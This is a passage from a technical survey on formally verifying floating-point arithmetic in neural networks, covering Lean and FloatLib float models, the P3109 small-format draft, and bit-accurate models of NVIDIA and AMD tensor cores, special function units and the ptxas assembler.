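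Logical equality compares bit patterns, while a program's `==` follows IEEE 754. One can therefore prove that nan = nan, although `nan == nan` evaluates to false, and that 0.0 and −0.0 are different, although `==` treats them as equal. Logical equality has to distinguish the two zeros because if +0 and −0 were logically equal, 1/(+0) and 1/(−0) would be too, and +∞ would equal −∞.

The additions in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) are smaller and include constants for infinity and NaN and new conversions from integers. The release also connected conversions between floats and fixed-width signed integers to the model. It fixed three bugs, two in the proof checker and one in Lean's runtime, that made it possible to prove a false statement with a deliberately constructed input. A researcher at OpenAI found them using the company's internal models. Ordinary source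 code does not trigger them, but they matter to anyone who checks proofs from an untrusted source.

The logical model covers the four basic operations, square roots and comparisons, but it lacks the fused multiply-add and trigonometric functions, and these gaps affect neural networks. A user can prove facts about the sine of a float by letting Lean run the compiled code and accept the answer, but Lean then records a new axiom for that answer. Compiled programs also replace the model with native instructions. Lean's developers have extensively tested that the two agree on all supported platforms, but they have not proved it, so the agreement is part of the trusted base.

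The manual advises against building a larger library on these models. It recommends writing one separately and proving that its operations agree with Lean's.

### FloatLib: one specification, several implementations

FloatLib is such a separate library. George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026) describe it as the first Lean library to combine support for binary and decimal IEEE formats, several newer formats and user-defined ones with fast, proved implementations. Users define a binary format by the widths of its exponent and fraction fields, the exponent bias and the codes for exceptional values.

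Each operation has an encoded specification, a function from bit patterns to bit patterns. For addition, this function decodes the inputs, adds them exactly, rounds once and encodes the result. It also determines the sign of a zero and how infinities and NaNs are handled. This definition is convenient in proofs but slow to run, because the exact sum of a very large and a very small number can have hundreds of bits.

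FloatLib therefore adds faster implementations, which it calls backends. A certified backend consists of an implementation `run` and a Lean proof that `run = spec` for every input, including exceptional ones. For 8-bit formats, a backend can be a table of results for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. For larger formats, the backends work on machine words and discard bits that cannot affect the result.

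Discarding bits before rounding can change the result. To round to nearest, an implementation needs the bits it will keep, the next bit (the guard bit) and a "sticky" bit that records whether any later bit is nonzero. Suppose it must divide 5, or 101 in binary, by 4 and round to an integer. The kept part is 1, the guard bit is 0 and the rest is nonzero, so the answer is 1. Now suppose it first drops one bit and records the loss by setting the new last bit to 1. This turns 101 into 11, and dividing by the remaining 2 gives 3/2. The sticky bit is now in the guard position, which creates a false tie that rounds to 2.

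George and colleagues prove that the early shift is harmless if it is at least two places shorter than the full shift. They also found a related error in SoftPosit, a library for posits, a different number format. The library's fused multiply-add overwrote the sticky information just before the final rounding, so it treated a near-tie as an exact tie.

A proof about a neural network usually needs real numbers rather than bit patterns. Let val(x) be the real value of the bit pattern x, and let ⊕ be FloatLib's encoded addition. For formats that follow IEEE conventions, George and colleagues prove

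val(x ⊕ y) = R(val(x) + val(y))

if x, y and the result are finite. Together with the half-unit theorem, this bounds the error of the encoded addition by half a unit. The same holds for subtraction, multiplication and the fused multiply-add, and for division if the divisor is not zero.

The finiteness condition is necessary. If x and y are both the largest float32 number, x ⊕ y is infinity, whereas R returns about 6.8 × 10³⁸. Lean requires val to return a real number even for infinity, and FloatLib defines that number as 0, so without the condition the equation would set 0 equal to about 6.8 × 10³⁸.

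The theorem applies to float32, bfloat16 and the 8-bit format E5M2, but not to E4M3FN, another 8-bit format used in machine learning, which has NaNs but no infinity. FloatLib still has an encoded specification for E4M3FN, but a proof about the format's real values needs a different theorem.

The proofs show that the backends agree with the specification, but any error in the specification would carry over to all of them. George and colleagues therefore compared their binary model with Berkeley TestFloat, an independent test suite. In 102,454,320 evaluations, all five status flags and all non-NaN results matched, and the NaNs agreed in kind. However, about 96% of these evaluations tested the fused multiply-add, leaving only about 4% for all the other operations.

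FloatLib is too slow to run a sizeable neural network and is more useful for defining correct results. In one benchmark, a step that included a float32 addition took a median of 138.6 nanoseconds with FloatLib and 22.9 with Berkeley SoftFloat, a software implementation without FloatLib's proofs.

### One rounding or two

A fused multiply-add rounds once, whereas a multiplication followed by an addition rounds twice. George and colleagues show the difference in a 24-bit format with 8 exponent bits and 16 bits of precision. Take

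a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹, b = −1.

The format represents all three numbers exactly, and the exact product is

ax = 1 − 2⁻¹⁸.

The fused operation keeps this product exact, adds b and gets −2⁻¹⁸. The format contains that number, so the final rounding changes nothing.

With separate operations, the machine rounds the product before adding b. Floating-point numbers just below 1 are 2⁻¹⁶ apart, so the product lies between the neighbours 1 − 2⁻¹⁶ and 1. In Flocq's terms, c is −16 and the scaled value is 65,535.75. The nearest integer is 65,536, so the product rounds to 1. Adding b then gives 0.

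Both machines follow IEEE 754, but they compute different functions. George and colleagues prove that the fused result is always within half a unit of ax + b when the inputs and the result are finite. Half a unit at −2⁻¹⁸ is 2⁻³⁴, but the unfused result, 0, is off by 2⁻¹⁸, 65,536 times as much. So a proof that uses the fused theorem is invalid for code that multiplies and adds separately. A compiler can cause this mismatch even if the source program doesn't change. TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics*, part of the documentation of a Lean framework for neural networks, warns that CUDA may choose a fused multiply-add.

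### Subtraction and subnormal numbers

By Sterbenz's lemma, subtracting two nearby floating-point numbers causes no rounding error. More precisely, if u and v are positive floating-point numbers with u ≤ 2v and v ≤ 2u, the format can represent u − v exactly. Both numbers are integer multiples of the finer of their two spacings, so their difference is too. The difference is also no larger in magnitude than the smaller number, so it needs no more bits.

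The lemma is useful because many algorithms recover a rounding error by subtracting two nearby numbers. FloatLib's version needs no assumption that the result is finite, because the difference cannot be larger than the inputs.

But the lemma fails on a machine that flushes subnormal results to zero. Take the float32 numbers

u = 1.5 × 2⁻¹²⁶ and v = 2⁻¹²⁶.

Both are normal numbers, and each is at most twice the other. Their difference is 2⁻¹²⁷, which is subnormal. With gradual underflow, the machine returns exactly 2⁻¹²⁷. With flushing, it returns 0, so the relative error is 100%. Checking that the inputs are normal does not prevent this error, since the subtraction creates the subnormal number.

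This matters in practice on GPUs because PTX has a float32 subtraction that keeps subnormals and a variant, marked `.ftz`, that flushes them to zero. A proof that uses Sterbenz's lemma has to establish which one the kernel uses.

### FLoPS and formats with very few bits

IEEE 754 works less well for formats of 8 bits or fewer. If an 8-bit format with 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits followed IEEE 754's conventions, it would use 16 of its 256 codes for infinities and NaNs and one more for a second zero. IEEE's P3109 working group is preparing a standard for small machine-learning formats that wastes fewer codes. Each format has a single zero and a single NaN. A user chooses the total number of bits, the precision, whether the format has negative numbers and whether it has infinities.

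*FLoPS* (Chang, Park and Lim, 2026) formalizes the draft in Lean and proves that bit patterns and values correspond one to one in every format the draft allows. In the process, Chang, Park and Lim found several errors in the draft, including a wrong code for infinity and wrong maximum exponents in some unsigned formats. The working group has corrected them.

The precision can be as low as one bit. A signed 4-bit format with one bit of precision and infinities contains only these values:

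0, ±⅛, ±¼, ±½, ±1, ±2, ±4, ±∞ and NaN.

Every finite nonzero number is a power of two with a significand of 1, so "ties to even" cannot mean rounding to the even significand. P3109 instead rounds ties to the number with the even exponent. For example, ¾ is halfway between ½ = 2⁻¹ and 1 = 2⁰ and rounds up to 1, while 1½ is halfway between 1 and 2 = 2¹ and rounds down to 1.

Flocq's construction cannot express this rule because its rounding function, rnd, takes only the scaled value as input. Both ¾ and 1½ have the scaled value 1.5, but rnd would have to return 2 for one and 1 for the other. Chang and colleagues therefore give their rounding function the exponent as a second input.

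The unusual tie rule can invalidate known theorems. ExtractScalar is an algorithm that splits a number x into a high part and a low part by adding a large power of two, σ, and then subtracting it. If |x| ≤ 2⁻ʲσ, the high part should also be no larger than 2⁻ʲσ. Chang and colleagues prove this bound for signed formats with at least two bits of precision and show that it fails with one bit. In the 4-bit format above, σ = 2, x = 1 and j = 1 give a limit of 1. The sum σ + x = 3 lies halfway between 2 and 4 and rounds to 4 because 4 has the even exponent. Subtracting σ leaves a high part of 2, which is twice the limit.

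P3109 also allows saturation, in which a result that is too large becomes the largest finite number instead of infinity. This rescues a different algorithm, FastTwoSum, which calculates

s = R(a + b), z = R(s − a), t = R(b − z).

With rounding to nearest, t is exactly the rounding error of the sum if the exponent of a is at least that of b. Earlier proofs excluded overflow. Chang and colleagues found that with saturation, t is exactly the amount lost to overflow in any rounding mode. For example, in the 4-bit format, 4 + 4 saturates to s = 4, so z = 0 and t = 4, and s + t gives the true sum, 8.

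The draft standard also includes stochastic rounding, which helps when training adds small updates to large weights. Suppose neighbouring representable numbers are 1 apart and an update adds 0.25 to a weight of 8. Rounding to nearest returns 8 every time, so the weight never changes. Stochastic rounding returns 9 with probability ¼ and 8 otherwise, which gives 8.25 on average.

A chip has only a limited number of random bits for this choice, and P3109 defines three ways of using them. Chang and colleagues prove that the fastest variant, with N random bits, has a bias of −2^−(N+1) relative to the spacing. Another variant is unbiased if its input has unlimited precision, and the third is unbiased for finite-precision inputs too. FloatLib takes the random bits as an explicit input and proves only that the result belongs to the format, which does not rule out bias.

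Chang and colleagues describe their Lean development as a specification rather than a program, but later released an executable version. George and colleagues compared this version with FloatLib on three P3109 formats without saturation, and all 529,152 results matched. The two teams worked from different drafts of the standard, so the agreement is some evidence that both read the shared rules correctly.

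### From software operations to accelerator instructions

All these theorems are about mathematical functions or about software inside a proof assistant. George and colleagues state that their proofs do not verify machine instructions, and they named FloatLib's optional link to the processor's own arithmetic `NativeFPU.Unchecked`. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Geoffrey Irving pointed out that chip makers verify much of their hardware, but outsiders do not see the proofs because the circuit designs are proprietary.

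A proof about a GPU that uses FloatLib must therefore show or assume that each instruction computes the same function as the matching FloatLib operation. This is a modest assumption for an ordinary float32 addition, since the instruction is meant to follow IEEE 754, but a much stronger one for a whole dot product. Even when the scalar operations match, CUDA may add the products in a different order from the one in the proof, so the proof needs either a model of CUDA's order or an error bound that holds for every order.

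Matrix units, many of which do not follow IEEE 754, may not perform these scalar operations. In the MX format, a block of 32 low-precision numbers shares one scale. FloatLib defines the dot product of two such blocks as an exact sum, rounded once to float32. A chip that drops low bits while adding computes a different function, so FloatLib's theorem about the exact sum does not apply to it.

A proof about an elementary function applies only to the algorithm it verifies. Faissole, Geneau de Lamarlière and Melquiond verified a method, for use in Coq proofs, that encloses eˣ between two floating-point numbers. According to George and colleagues, the proof covers the method's tables and bit manipulations. It would apply to a GPU's exponential only if the GPU used the same method and rounded every step the same way.

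## The arithmetic of tensor cores and special function units, recovered by testing

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and tensor cores, which accelerate it, do not follow IEEE 754 for most number formats. NVIDIA does not specify what arithmetic they use instead, so researchers have inferred it by testing. They run chosen inputs, study the output bits and write a bit-accurate model, a program meant to return exactly the same bits as the chip.

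### Adding several products at once

When a tensor core computes D = AB + C, each entry of D is a dot product added to an old value c from the accumulator:

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ.

A chain of IEEE 754 operations would normalize and round after every term. Normalizing means shifting the significand back into the range from 1 to 2 and adjusting the exponent. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, explain that the circuitry for this is relatively expensive and that AI workloads tend to tolerate rounding errors. NVIDIA's units therefore handle several terms together:

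1. They multiply each pair without rounding.
2. They find the largest exponent among the products and c.
3. They shift all the significands to match that exponent and cut off any bits beyond a fixed width.
4. They add everything that is left.
5. They normalize the total once and convert it to the output format.

The block size is the number of products that the unit adds in one pass. If the dot product is longer, the result of one block becomes the c of the next. The extra alignment bits are the bits that step 3 keeps beyond the 23 fractional bits of float32. Truncation drops bits whatever their value, so even a remainder just below one unit in the last place kept is lost. The normalization point is where the unit brings the significand back into range, which here happens only at the end. The total can grow beyond 2 before then, so the adder also needs a few carry bits at the top. An earlier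 paper, *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), points out that a unit can lose bits in both step 3 and step 5, and a model needs a rule for each.

For example, let c be 1 and let there be four products of 2⁻¹² × 2⁻¹², each equal to 2⁻²⁴:

```
                 no extra bits            one extra bit
                 (23 fractional bits)     (24 fractional bits)

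c                1                        1
each product     0                        2⁻²⁴
total            1                        1 + 4 × 2⁻²⁴
result           1                        1 + 2⁻²²
```

The exact sum is 1 + 2⁻²², which float32 can represent. NVIDIA's V100 has no extra alignment bits and returns 1, while the A100 has one extra bit and returns the exact sum. A chain of ordinary float32 additions that starts from c also returns 1, because each 1 + 2⁻²⁴ is a tie that rounds to 1, so this input does not distinguish the V100's method from that chain.

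### Letting a solver design the experiments

Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, tested tensor cores with the help of SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a logical formula or prove that none exist. They wrote the possible behaviours of a tensor core as formulas and used a solver to find inputs on which two of these behaviours differ. They then ran those inputs on Volta, Turing and Ampere GPUs. Each output ruled out at least one of the two behaviours.

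The Volta and Turing tensor cores truncate numbers when aligning them for addition, rather than rounding the exact sum towards zero as *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* had concluded. For 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰, rounding towards zero would give 2 − 2⁻²³, the largest float32 number that does not exceed the exact result. The units return 2 because alignment truncates 2⁻⁴⁰ to zero before the subtraction. The two methods give the same result when both numbers have the same sign, which explains the earlier finding. The difference matters in proofs because rounding towards zero never gives a result larger in magnitude than the exact one.

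The solver also showed that Volta and Turing need three carry bits, as expected for units that add five terms (four products and c). The earlier study had found inputs that needed only two. In 73 seconds, the solver cvc5 found an input that needs the third bit, and the GPUs returned the answer that three bits would give. Valpey and colleagues then used a solver to prove that a fourth bit would never change the result. Ampere adds nine terms, so the corresponding search should show that its unit needs four bits, but both solvers ran for six hours without an answer.

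The model can be used to check claims about algorithms. Two published methods imitate float32 multiplication on tensor cores by splitting each input into a 16-bit number and a 16-bit remainder. The newer one, by Ootomo and Yokota, does the final addition outside the tensor core to avoid truncation, which should make it more accurate. In under five minutes, cvc5 found an input on which it is less accurate than the older one, returning 1 where the older method returns 1 + 2⁻²³. The older method adds c inside the tensor core, where the unnormalized total still has its last bit, while the newer method normalizes the total first and loses that bit. The newer method may still be more accurate on most inputs, but it is not more accurate on all of them.

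However, a solver can only compare candidates that people have written down. Valpey and colleagues did not report a feature that affects a large share of ordinary inputs.

### Bit-accurate models of NVIDIA's tensor cores

The feature concerns products of 2 or more. When the V100 adds three products to c = 0, one equal to 2.25 and two equal to 2⁻²³, the result depends on which factors produced the 2.25. The result is 2.25 + 2⁻²² if the factors were 1.5 × 1.5, and 2.25 if they were 1 × 2.25.

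The unit takes a product's exponent to be the sum of its factors' exponents. For 1.5 × 1.5 that sum is 0, and the unit keeps the product unnormalized, as 10.01 in binary, so 2⁻²³ still fits in the window of bits it retains. For 1 × 2.25 the sum is 1, because 2.25 has exponent 1, so the window moves up by one bit and 2⁻²³ is cut off. The output therefore depends on the factors and not only on the values of the products, so a specification that takes the exact products as its inputs cannot describe this unit.

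Khattak and Mikaitis found this behaviour by following targeted tests with random ones. They first ran inputs designed to reveal known features, such as the block size, and built a model from the results. They then compared the model with the GPU on sets of about 10⁷ random inputs. When the two disagreed, they studied the failures, changed the model, added new tests and started again. An expert still has to guess the missing feature in each round, and Khattak and Mikaitis describe full automation as an open problem.

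The first round revealed the unnormalized products. A user's report of mismatches on GitHub revealed another feature. When c is 0 and all products are very small, the A100 never aligns to an exponent below −132. It keeps 24 fractional bits, so anything smaller than 2⁻¹⁵⁶ is lost. In one test, the products add up to exactly 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive float32 number, and the GPU returns it. Replacing a product of 2⁻¹⁵⁶ with two products of 2⁻¹⁵⁷ leaves the exact sum unchanged, but the GPU then returns 0.

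After these corrections, the models matched on the entire test set for eleven GPUs, from the V100 to the B200. They cover the 16-bit formats, NVIDIA's 19-bit TensorFloat32 and two 8-bit formats. For 64-bit numbers no special model is necessary, because the tensor cores carry out a chain of fused multiply-adds that complies with IEEE 754. These are some of the recovered values for float32 output:

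| GPU | Input format | Block size | Fractional bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | float16 | 4 | 23 |
| A100 | float16, bfloat16 | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | float16, bfloat16 | 16 | 25 |
| L40S | 8-bit | 16 | 13 |
| H100, native 8-bit instruction | 8-bit | 32 | 13 |
| B200, native 8-bit instruction | 8-bit | 32 | 25 |

All of them truncate when they convert the total to float32, but round to nearest when the output is float16.

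With 13 fractional bits, a product of 2⁻¹⁴ is lost when added to an accumulator of 1. The same happens in every later block, so the accumulator stays at 1 even after thousands of such products. The B200 keeps 12 more bits, so it does not lose products of this size.

A program can multiply 8-bit matrices on the H100 with either of two PTX instructions, `wgmma` or `mma.sync`. `wgmma` uses the native 8-bit unit. For `mma.sync`, the assembler converts the inputs to float16 and uses the float16 tensor core. In this case, that core distributes pairs of products alternately over two groups, adds c only at the end and rounds to nearest. The two PTX instructions therefore use different arithmetic for the same mathematical operation, so a model has to specify which machine instruction it describes.

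Khattak and Mikaitis compared three models of the V100 on 100,000 random float16 inputs between −128 and 128. An early model by Hickmann and Bradford gave the wrong bits for 55.4% of the inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis's own model was wrong for 22.5% when built from targeted tests alone, and for none after refinement. But the choice of inputs can hide a model's errors. On one set of very small bfloat16 inputs, the unrefined models of the A100 also had no mismatches, although they lacked two features of the hardware.

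No test set can come close to covering every case. Sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers have 256³², or about 10⁷⁷, possible combinations, so 10⁷ tests cover only about 10⁻⁷⁰ of them. Khattak and Mikaitis argue that random testing still works well because the units are simple. Truncation discards bits without keeping track of them, which removes many of the special cases that a correctly rounding adder must handle. Their argument is plausible for NVIDIA's units, but AMD's are less simple.

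### Reconstructing a whole instruction

An A100 tensor-core instruction for float16 can take 16 products per entry, twice the block size, so a model must also specify how the two blocks combine. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *Hawkeye* using large numbers that cancel. They set a chosen group of terms to 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, so that the group summed to zero, and set every other term to 2⁻²⁰. If the hardware adds the chosen group on its own first, the large numbers cancel before the small ones are added, and the result is the same as if the group had contained only zeros. If the hardware adds large and small numbers in the same addition, the alignment step cuts off the small ones.

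They tried every possible set. Apart from single terms, the only set with this property on Ampere was c and the first eight products. The hardware therefore adds c and the first eight products, normalizes and truncates the result, and then adds the last eight. On Hopper it adds all sixteen products and c in one pass. Software models based on these findings reproduced 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 tiles without a wrong bit, as well as products of 4096 × 4096 matrices.

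*Hawkeye* is meant for auditing. A customer who pays for a large model can repeat parts of the computation on an ordinary processor, and if the bits differ, the provider cannot attribute the difference to the hardware. This only works if *Hawkeye*'s model of the arithmetic is correct for the exact instructions that the provider ran. The paper leaves convolutions, attention and integration into full models to future work.

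They confirmed much of what Khattak and Mikaitis had found with their own tests, including the unnormalized products and the limit at −132. They describe Ampere's accumulator as having a 24-bit significand, including the leading bit, but in their test 2⁻²⁴ survives next to 1, which requires 24 bits after the binary point. If the significand is taken to have 24 bits after the point, their model agrees with Khattak and Mikaitis's.

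One example in the paper is inconsistent with its other findings. For the sum 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001, Badash and colleagues report 0 on the L40S and 0.0020 on the A100, although they find that the two GPUs' generations use the same arithmetic. Next to 65,504, the last of 24 fractional bits is worth 2⁻⁹, about 0.00195, so both GPUs should cut 0.001 to zero and return 0. Perhaps the A100 did not use its tensor cores in that run, in which case the example compares two different kinds of unit. The discrepancy does not undermine the 100,000 matching tiles.

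### AMD's matrix cores

*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) models AMD's matrix units, which AMD calls matrix cores, in three generations of its data-centre architecture, CDNA 1, 2 and 3. All three generations carry out a chain of fused multiply-adds for float32 inputs, but each adds differently for 16-bit inputs.

The CDNA 1 matrix unit adds a block of products and the addend c exactly, then rounds once to nearest. A block has 4 products for float16 inputs and 2 for bfloat16. This is close to the ideal dot product in FloatLib, but a longer sum is still rounded after each block. An earlier study reported that the unit keeps three extra alignment bits, which the new tests contradict.

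CDNA 2 has no common alignment step. It adds in pairs and rounds after every addition,

d = fl(c + fl(fl(p₁ + p₂) + fl(p₃ + p₄))),

where p₁ to p₄ are the products. It also flushes subnormal inputs and results to zero, unlike the other two generations. For bfloat16 it even has two sets of instructions, one of which works on groups of four products and the other on groups of two.

CDNA 3 resembles NVIDIA's units more closely. It truncates up to eight products to 24 fractional bits and adds them without normalizing. But it adds c afterwards, and when it has to shift c to match the products, it rounds c down, towards negative infinity. Negating every product and c therefore does not always just negate the result, so a proof about this chip cannot treat the negative case as a mirror image of the positive one. For example, the unit returns 1 for a product of 1 and c = 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, but returns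 −(1 + 2⁻²³) when both are negated.

The differences add up even in a sum of four products. Let c be 0 and let the products be 1, 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, 2⁻²⁵ and 2⁻²⁵. The exact sum is 1 + 1¼ × 2⁻²³, and the nearest float32 number is 1 + 2⁻²³. If the factors are float16 numbers and powers of two wherever possible, the recovered models give these results:

| Unit | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | cuts the three small products to 0 | 1 |
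| A100 | keeps only 2⁻²⁴ of them, then truncates it | 1 |
| H100, B200 | keep everything, then truncate the total | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| CDNA 1 | adds exactly, then rounds to nearest | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| CDNA 2 | rounds the first pair up to 1 + 2⁻²³; adding 2⁻²⁴ gives a tie, which goes up | 1 + 2⁻²² |
| CDNA 3 | keeps only 2⁻²⁴ of the small products; the tie goes down | 1 |

All these answers are within about one float32 spacing of the exact sum, but the error can be much larger when big terms cancel. On CDNA 3, Khattak and colleagues added products of 2³⁵ and −2³⁵ to c = 2¹⁰. The exact answer is 1,024, but the unit returned 0, because it aligns c to the largest product even after the products have cancelled.

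CDNA 3 was also the hardest to model. After two corrections, the model passed a million random tests in each of float16 and two other formats, and two million in the 8-bit formats. A run of 1.25 million float16 tests then produced one mismatch. The unit rounds down twice before the final rounding to nearest, and the model had one of these steps slightly wrong. The corrected model passed 10⁷ tests in each of the larger formats. A second sampling method, which chose each input bit at random, found no mismatches for CDNA 3, so it would not have revealed the error.

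The corrected model keeps 32 fractional bits in one step where the *MMA-Sim* paper gives 31. The program published with *MMA-Sim* also keeps 32, so the error is only in the paper's description. This is a reason to base a proof on a tested program, since anyone who formalized the description would have copied the error.

### Special functions, checked on every input

Softmax needs exponentials, which tensor cores do not compute. NVIDIA's GPUs have separate special function units for approximate exponentials, logarithms, sines and similar functions. Because e^x = 2^(x · log₂ e), a kernel can compute e^x with the instruction for powers of two. NVIDIA publishes error bounds for these instructions, but many different outputs can satisfy the same bound.

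Xie and Su (2026), in *SFU-Sim*, recovered the actual output bits. Published hardware designs suggested that such units divide the input range into segments and evaluate a quadratic polynomial on each,

C₀ + C₁x + C₂x²,

with coefficients from a table. For 2ˣ, the unit splits x into an integer n and a fraction f, evaluates 2ᶠ with one of 64 polynomials and uses n to set the exponent.

To compute sine or cosine, the hardware first converts the angle to a fraction of a full turn. Some inputs that agree in the first 24 bits of that fraction give different outputs, but inputs that agree in the first 25 bits always give the same output, so the unit uses exactly 25 bits. Xie and Su then fitted quadratics to stretches of the curve and compared the errors for different starting points. A quadratic fits badly when its stretch crosses a segment boundary, and the pattern of bad fits suggested 64 segments.

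Each observed output then limited the internal value to a narrow interval, and they calculated the coefficients from these intervals. The small error that remained in the quadratic term matched the error of a multiplier that leaves out some of the lowest-weight partial products when squaring, presumably to save circuitry.

A float32 function with a single input has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs, so Xie and Su tested all of them. For eight float32 instructions, the model matched the hardware on every input on an A100, an RTX 4060 and an RTX PRO 5000, using the same coefficients for all three GPUs. The tables for these instructions take up less than 10 kilobytes, whereas storing every output would take about 128 gigabytes.

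This is much stronger evidence than any test of a tensor core, because every input has been tested. We still have to assume that the chip gives the same answer each time and that other chips of the same model behave alike. Xie and Su do not claim that the circuit works as their model does, and a proof about outputs would not need that claim. Their model also lets us find the largest error in the unit's 2ᶠ by a finite calculation, since f takes only 2²³ values.

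The PTX instruction `ex2.approx.ftz.f32` becomes a single machine instruction on the tested GPUs. Without `.ftz`, the compiled code halves inputs below −126, computes the power and squares the result, which preserves subnormal outputs. A proof that uses the model must therefore account for which instruction sequence the assembler produced.

### What a proof could assume

A proof assistant can accept a recovered model as an axiom or, more cautiously, as a hypothesis of each theorem:

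for all a, b and c, H(a, b, c) = M(a, b, c).

Here H is what one machine instruction returns on one GPU generation, and M is the model. For tensor cores, the evidence for the equation consists of tests, and Khattak and colleagues calculated how much such tests can show. They assume that before testing, every mismatch rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N tests without a mismatch, the rate is below

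1 − ε^(1/(N+1)) ≈ ln(1/ε)/(N + 1)

with probability 1 − ε. For N = 10⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁶, this limit is 1.38 × 10⁻⁶.

That rate is small, but a network computes enough dot products for it to matter. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 4.3 billion dot products of length 16, so a mismatch rate at the limit would mean almost 6,000 wrong results in a single multiplication. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. Activations in a network have a different distribution, and an attacker who knew of a mismatch would deliberately choose inputs that trigger it.

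To use the model in a proof, we would first have to write it in the proof assistant's language. Current models are programs in MATLAB, C++ and similar languages, and translating them could introduce new errors. If the Lean definition were executable, we could run the same tests on it as on the original. The definition would have to cover infinities, NaNs and subnormal numbers, because a theorem about all inputs includes them.

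The proof must also show which machine instructions the kernel runs and how it chains them. Khattak and Mikaitis's MATLAB toolbox chains its blocks in one simple order and is not designed to match NVIDIA's matrix library, which selects from many algorithms based on the matrices' shape and format.

Many theorems could make do with a weaker assumption than equality of bits. Suppose a unit adds N products and c, aligns them to the exponent e and keeps f fractional bits. Each of the N + 1 terms loses less than 2ᵉ⁻ᶠ, so the alignment step causes a total error of less than

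(N + 1) × 2ᵉ⁻ᶠ.

Truncating the total to float32 adds an error of less than one spacing of the result. For float16 inputs, the alignment error is below 5 × 2ᵉ⁻²³ on the V100, and the same limit holds for one block on the A100 and the H100, although their bits differ.

Such a bound is also less likely to fail when someone discovers a new feature. Older models normalized every product first, which can only make e larger and the bound looser. They gave the wrong bits for many inputs, but an error bound derived from them would still have been correct, except for extremely small numbers. However, this kind of bound depends on the largest term rather than the result, so it gives little information when large terms cancel.

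Neither version binds the manufacturer. NVIDIA has changed the block size or the width in several generations and could do so again. Only NVIDIA or AMD could make a model part of the instruction set's contract, by publishing it as a specification. They could also check it against the circuit design, which outsiders cannot see. Otherwise, users can rerun the tests on their own chip and driver, and if a theorem states the model as an explicit hypothesis, they at least know what to test.

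## From PTX to machine code: an assembler and instruction set without public semantics

The recovered models of tensor cores and special function units describe machine instructions, whereas proofs about kernels are often about PTX. Only the assembler ptxas, which translates PTX into the machine language SASS, connects the two. NVIDIA publishes neither the source code of ptxas nor a semantics for SASS, so anyone who applies a PTX proof to a real chip has to trust the assembler.

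### What ptxas changes

An assembler for an ordinary processor mostly replaces each instruction with its bit pattern, but ptxas also chooses the instructions, orders them and assigns registers.

*Instruction Selection*, an unofficial account of ptxas 13.0.88 based on reverse engineering, describes how ptxas chooses instructions in two phases. ptxas first converts PTX operations into an internal language. It then optimizes the program and picks the final SASS instructions only near the end.

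Both ptxas and the compiler in the driver can reorder instructions and change the register allocation. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) reports that these changes can spoil carefully constructed memory tests, so it uses tests written directly in SASS. A PTX program can use any number of registers, but a SASS thread on a Turing GPU has only 255 general-purpose 32-bit registers. ptxas must therefore map several PTX registers to one physical register, and a mistake would overwrite a value that the program still needs.

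ptxas also controls timing. NVIDIA's recent chips rely on the compiler to track many dependencies between instructions. On Turing, each 128-bit instruction contains a 24-bit control code that specifies, among other things, how many cycles to wait. The package page of *basalt sass*, an independent assembler, warns that if the wait is one cycle too short, an instruction reads the old contents of a register and returns a wrong number without any error message. PTX has no counterpart to these codes, so a PTX proof cannot detect a wrong one.

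### The theorem a verified compiler would supply

CompCert, a C compiler for CPUs that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified in Coq, shows what a proof of this step looks like. They proved that if CompCert translates a program P into assembly code M, and P has no undefined behaviour, then M refines P, meaning that every behaviour of M is also a behaviour of P (B(M) ⊆ B(P)). An ordinary assembler, which users have to trust, then converts the assembly code to bytes, but it only encodes instructions that CompCert has already chosen and ordered. ptxas chooses and orders instructions itself, so much of its work resembles the verified part of CompCert.

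Outsiders cannot even state the same theorem for ptxas, because they have no definition of B(M) for SASS. The theorem would also have to cover many threads sharing memory, while CompCert's main theorem covers single-threaded programs.

A less ambitious approach is to check the output of ptxas separately for each kernel. CompCert handles register allocation this way, with an unverified program that computes an allocation and a verified checker that accepts or rejects it. Writing a checker for ptxas would not require knowing how ptxas works, but it would still require a semantics for SASS.

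Without such a theorem or checker, Koska and colleagues' assumption that ptxas is correct is unproven. NVIDIA's compilers have had relevant bugs before, such as one in CUDA 5.5 that swapped `volatile` loads.

### Undefined behaviour that PTX order hides

Even a correct ptxas would not be enough, because CompCert's condition about undefined behaviour applies to PTX too. For example, a 4-byte access to an address that is not a multiple of four is undefined. If a program can reach an undefined operation, the compiler may produce code that does anything, so a full proof has to show that no run reaches one.

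In a single-threaded program, one can follow each run up to its first undefined operation. Everything before that point is defined, so the semantics determines whether the run gets there. The obvious extension to several threads is to check every partial run that the memory model allows. Koska and colleagues give an example in which this method fails:

```
x and y start at 0; all accesses to them are relaxed, with scope .gpu

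Thread 0                          Thread 1
a = load x                        b = load y
if a = 1: undefined operation     store b to x
store 1 to y
```

Thread 0 reaches the undefined operation only if it reads 1 from x. Thread 1 would have to copy that 1 from y to x, and only thread 0 stores 1 to y. This store comes after the undefined operation in PTX order, so a partial run that stops just before the operation does not contain the store, and thread 1 can only copy 0. No partial run reaches the undefined operation, so the check approves the program.

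But thread 0 stores 1 to y whatever it reads from x, so ptxas may move the store to the front. The following can then happen:

1. Thread 0 stores 1 to y.
2. Thread 1 loads 1 from y and stores it to x.
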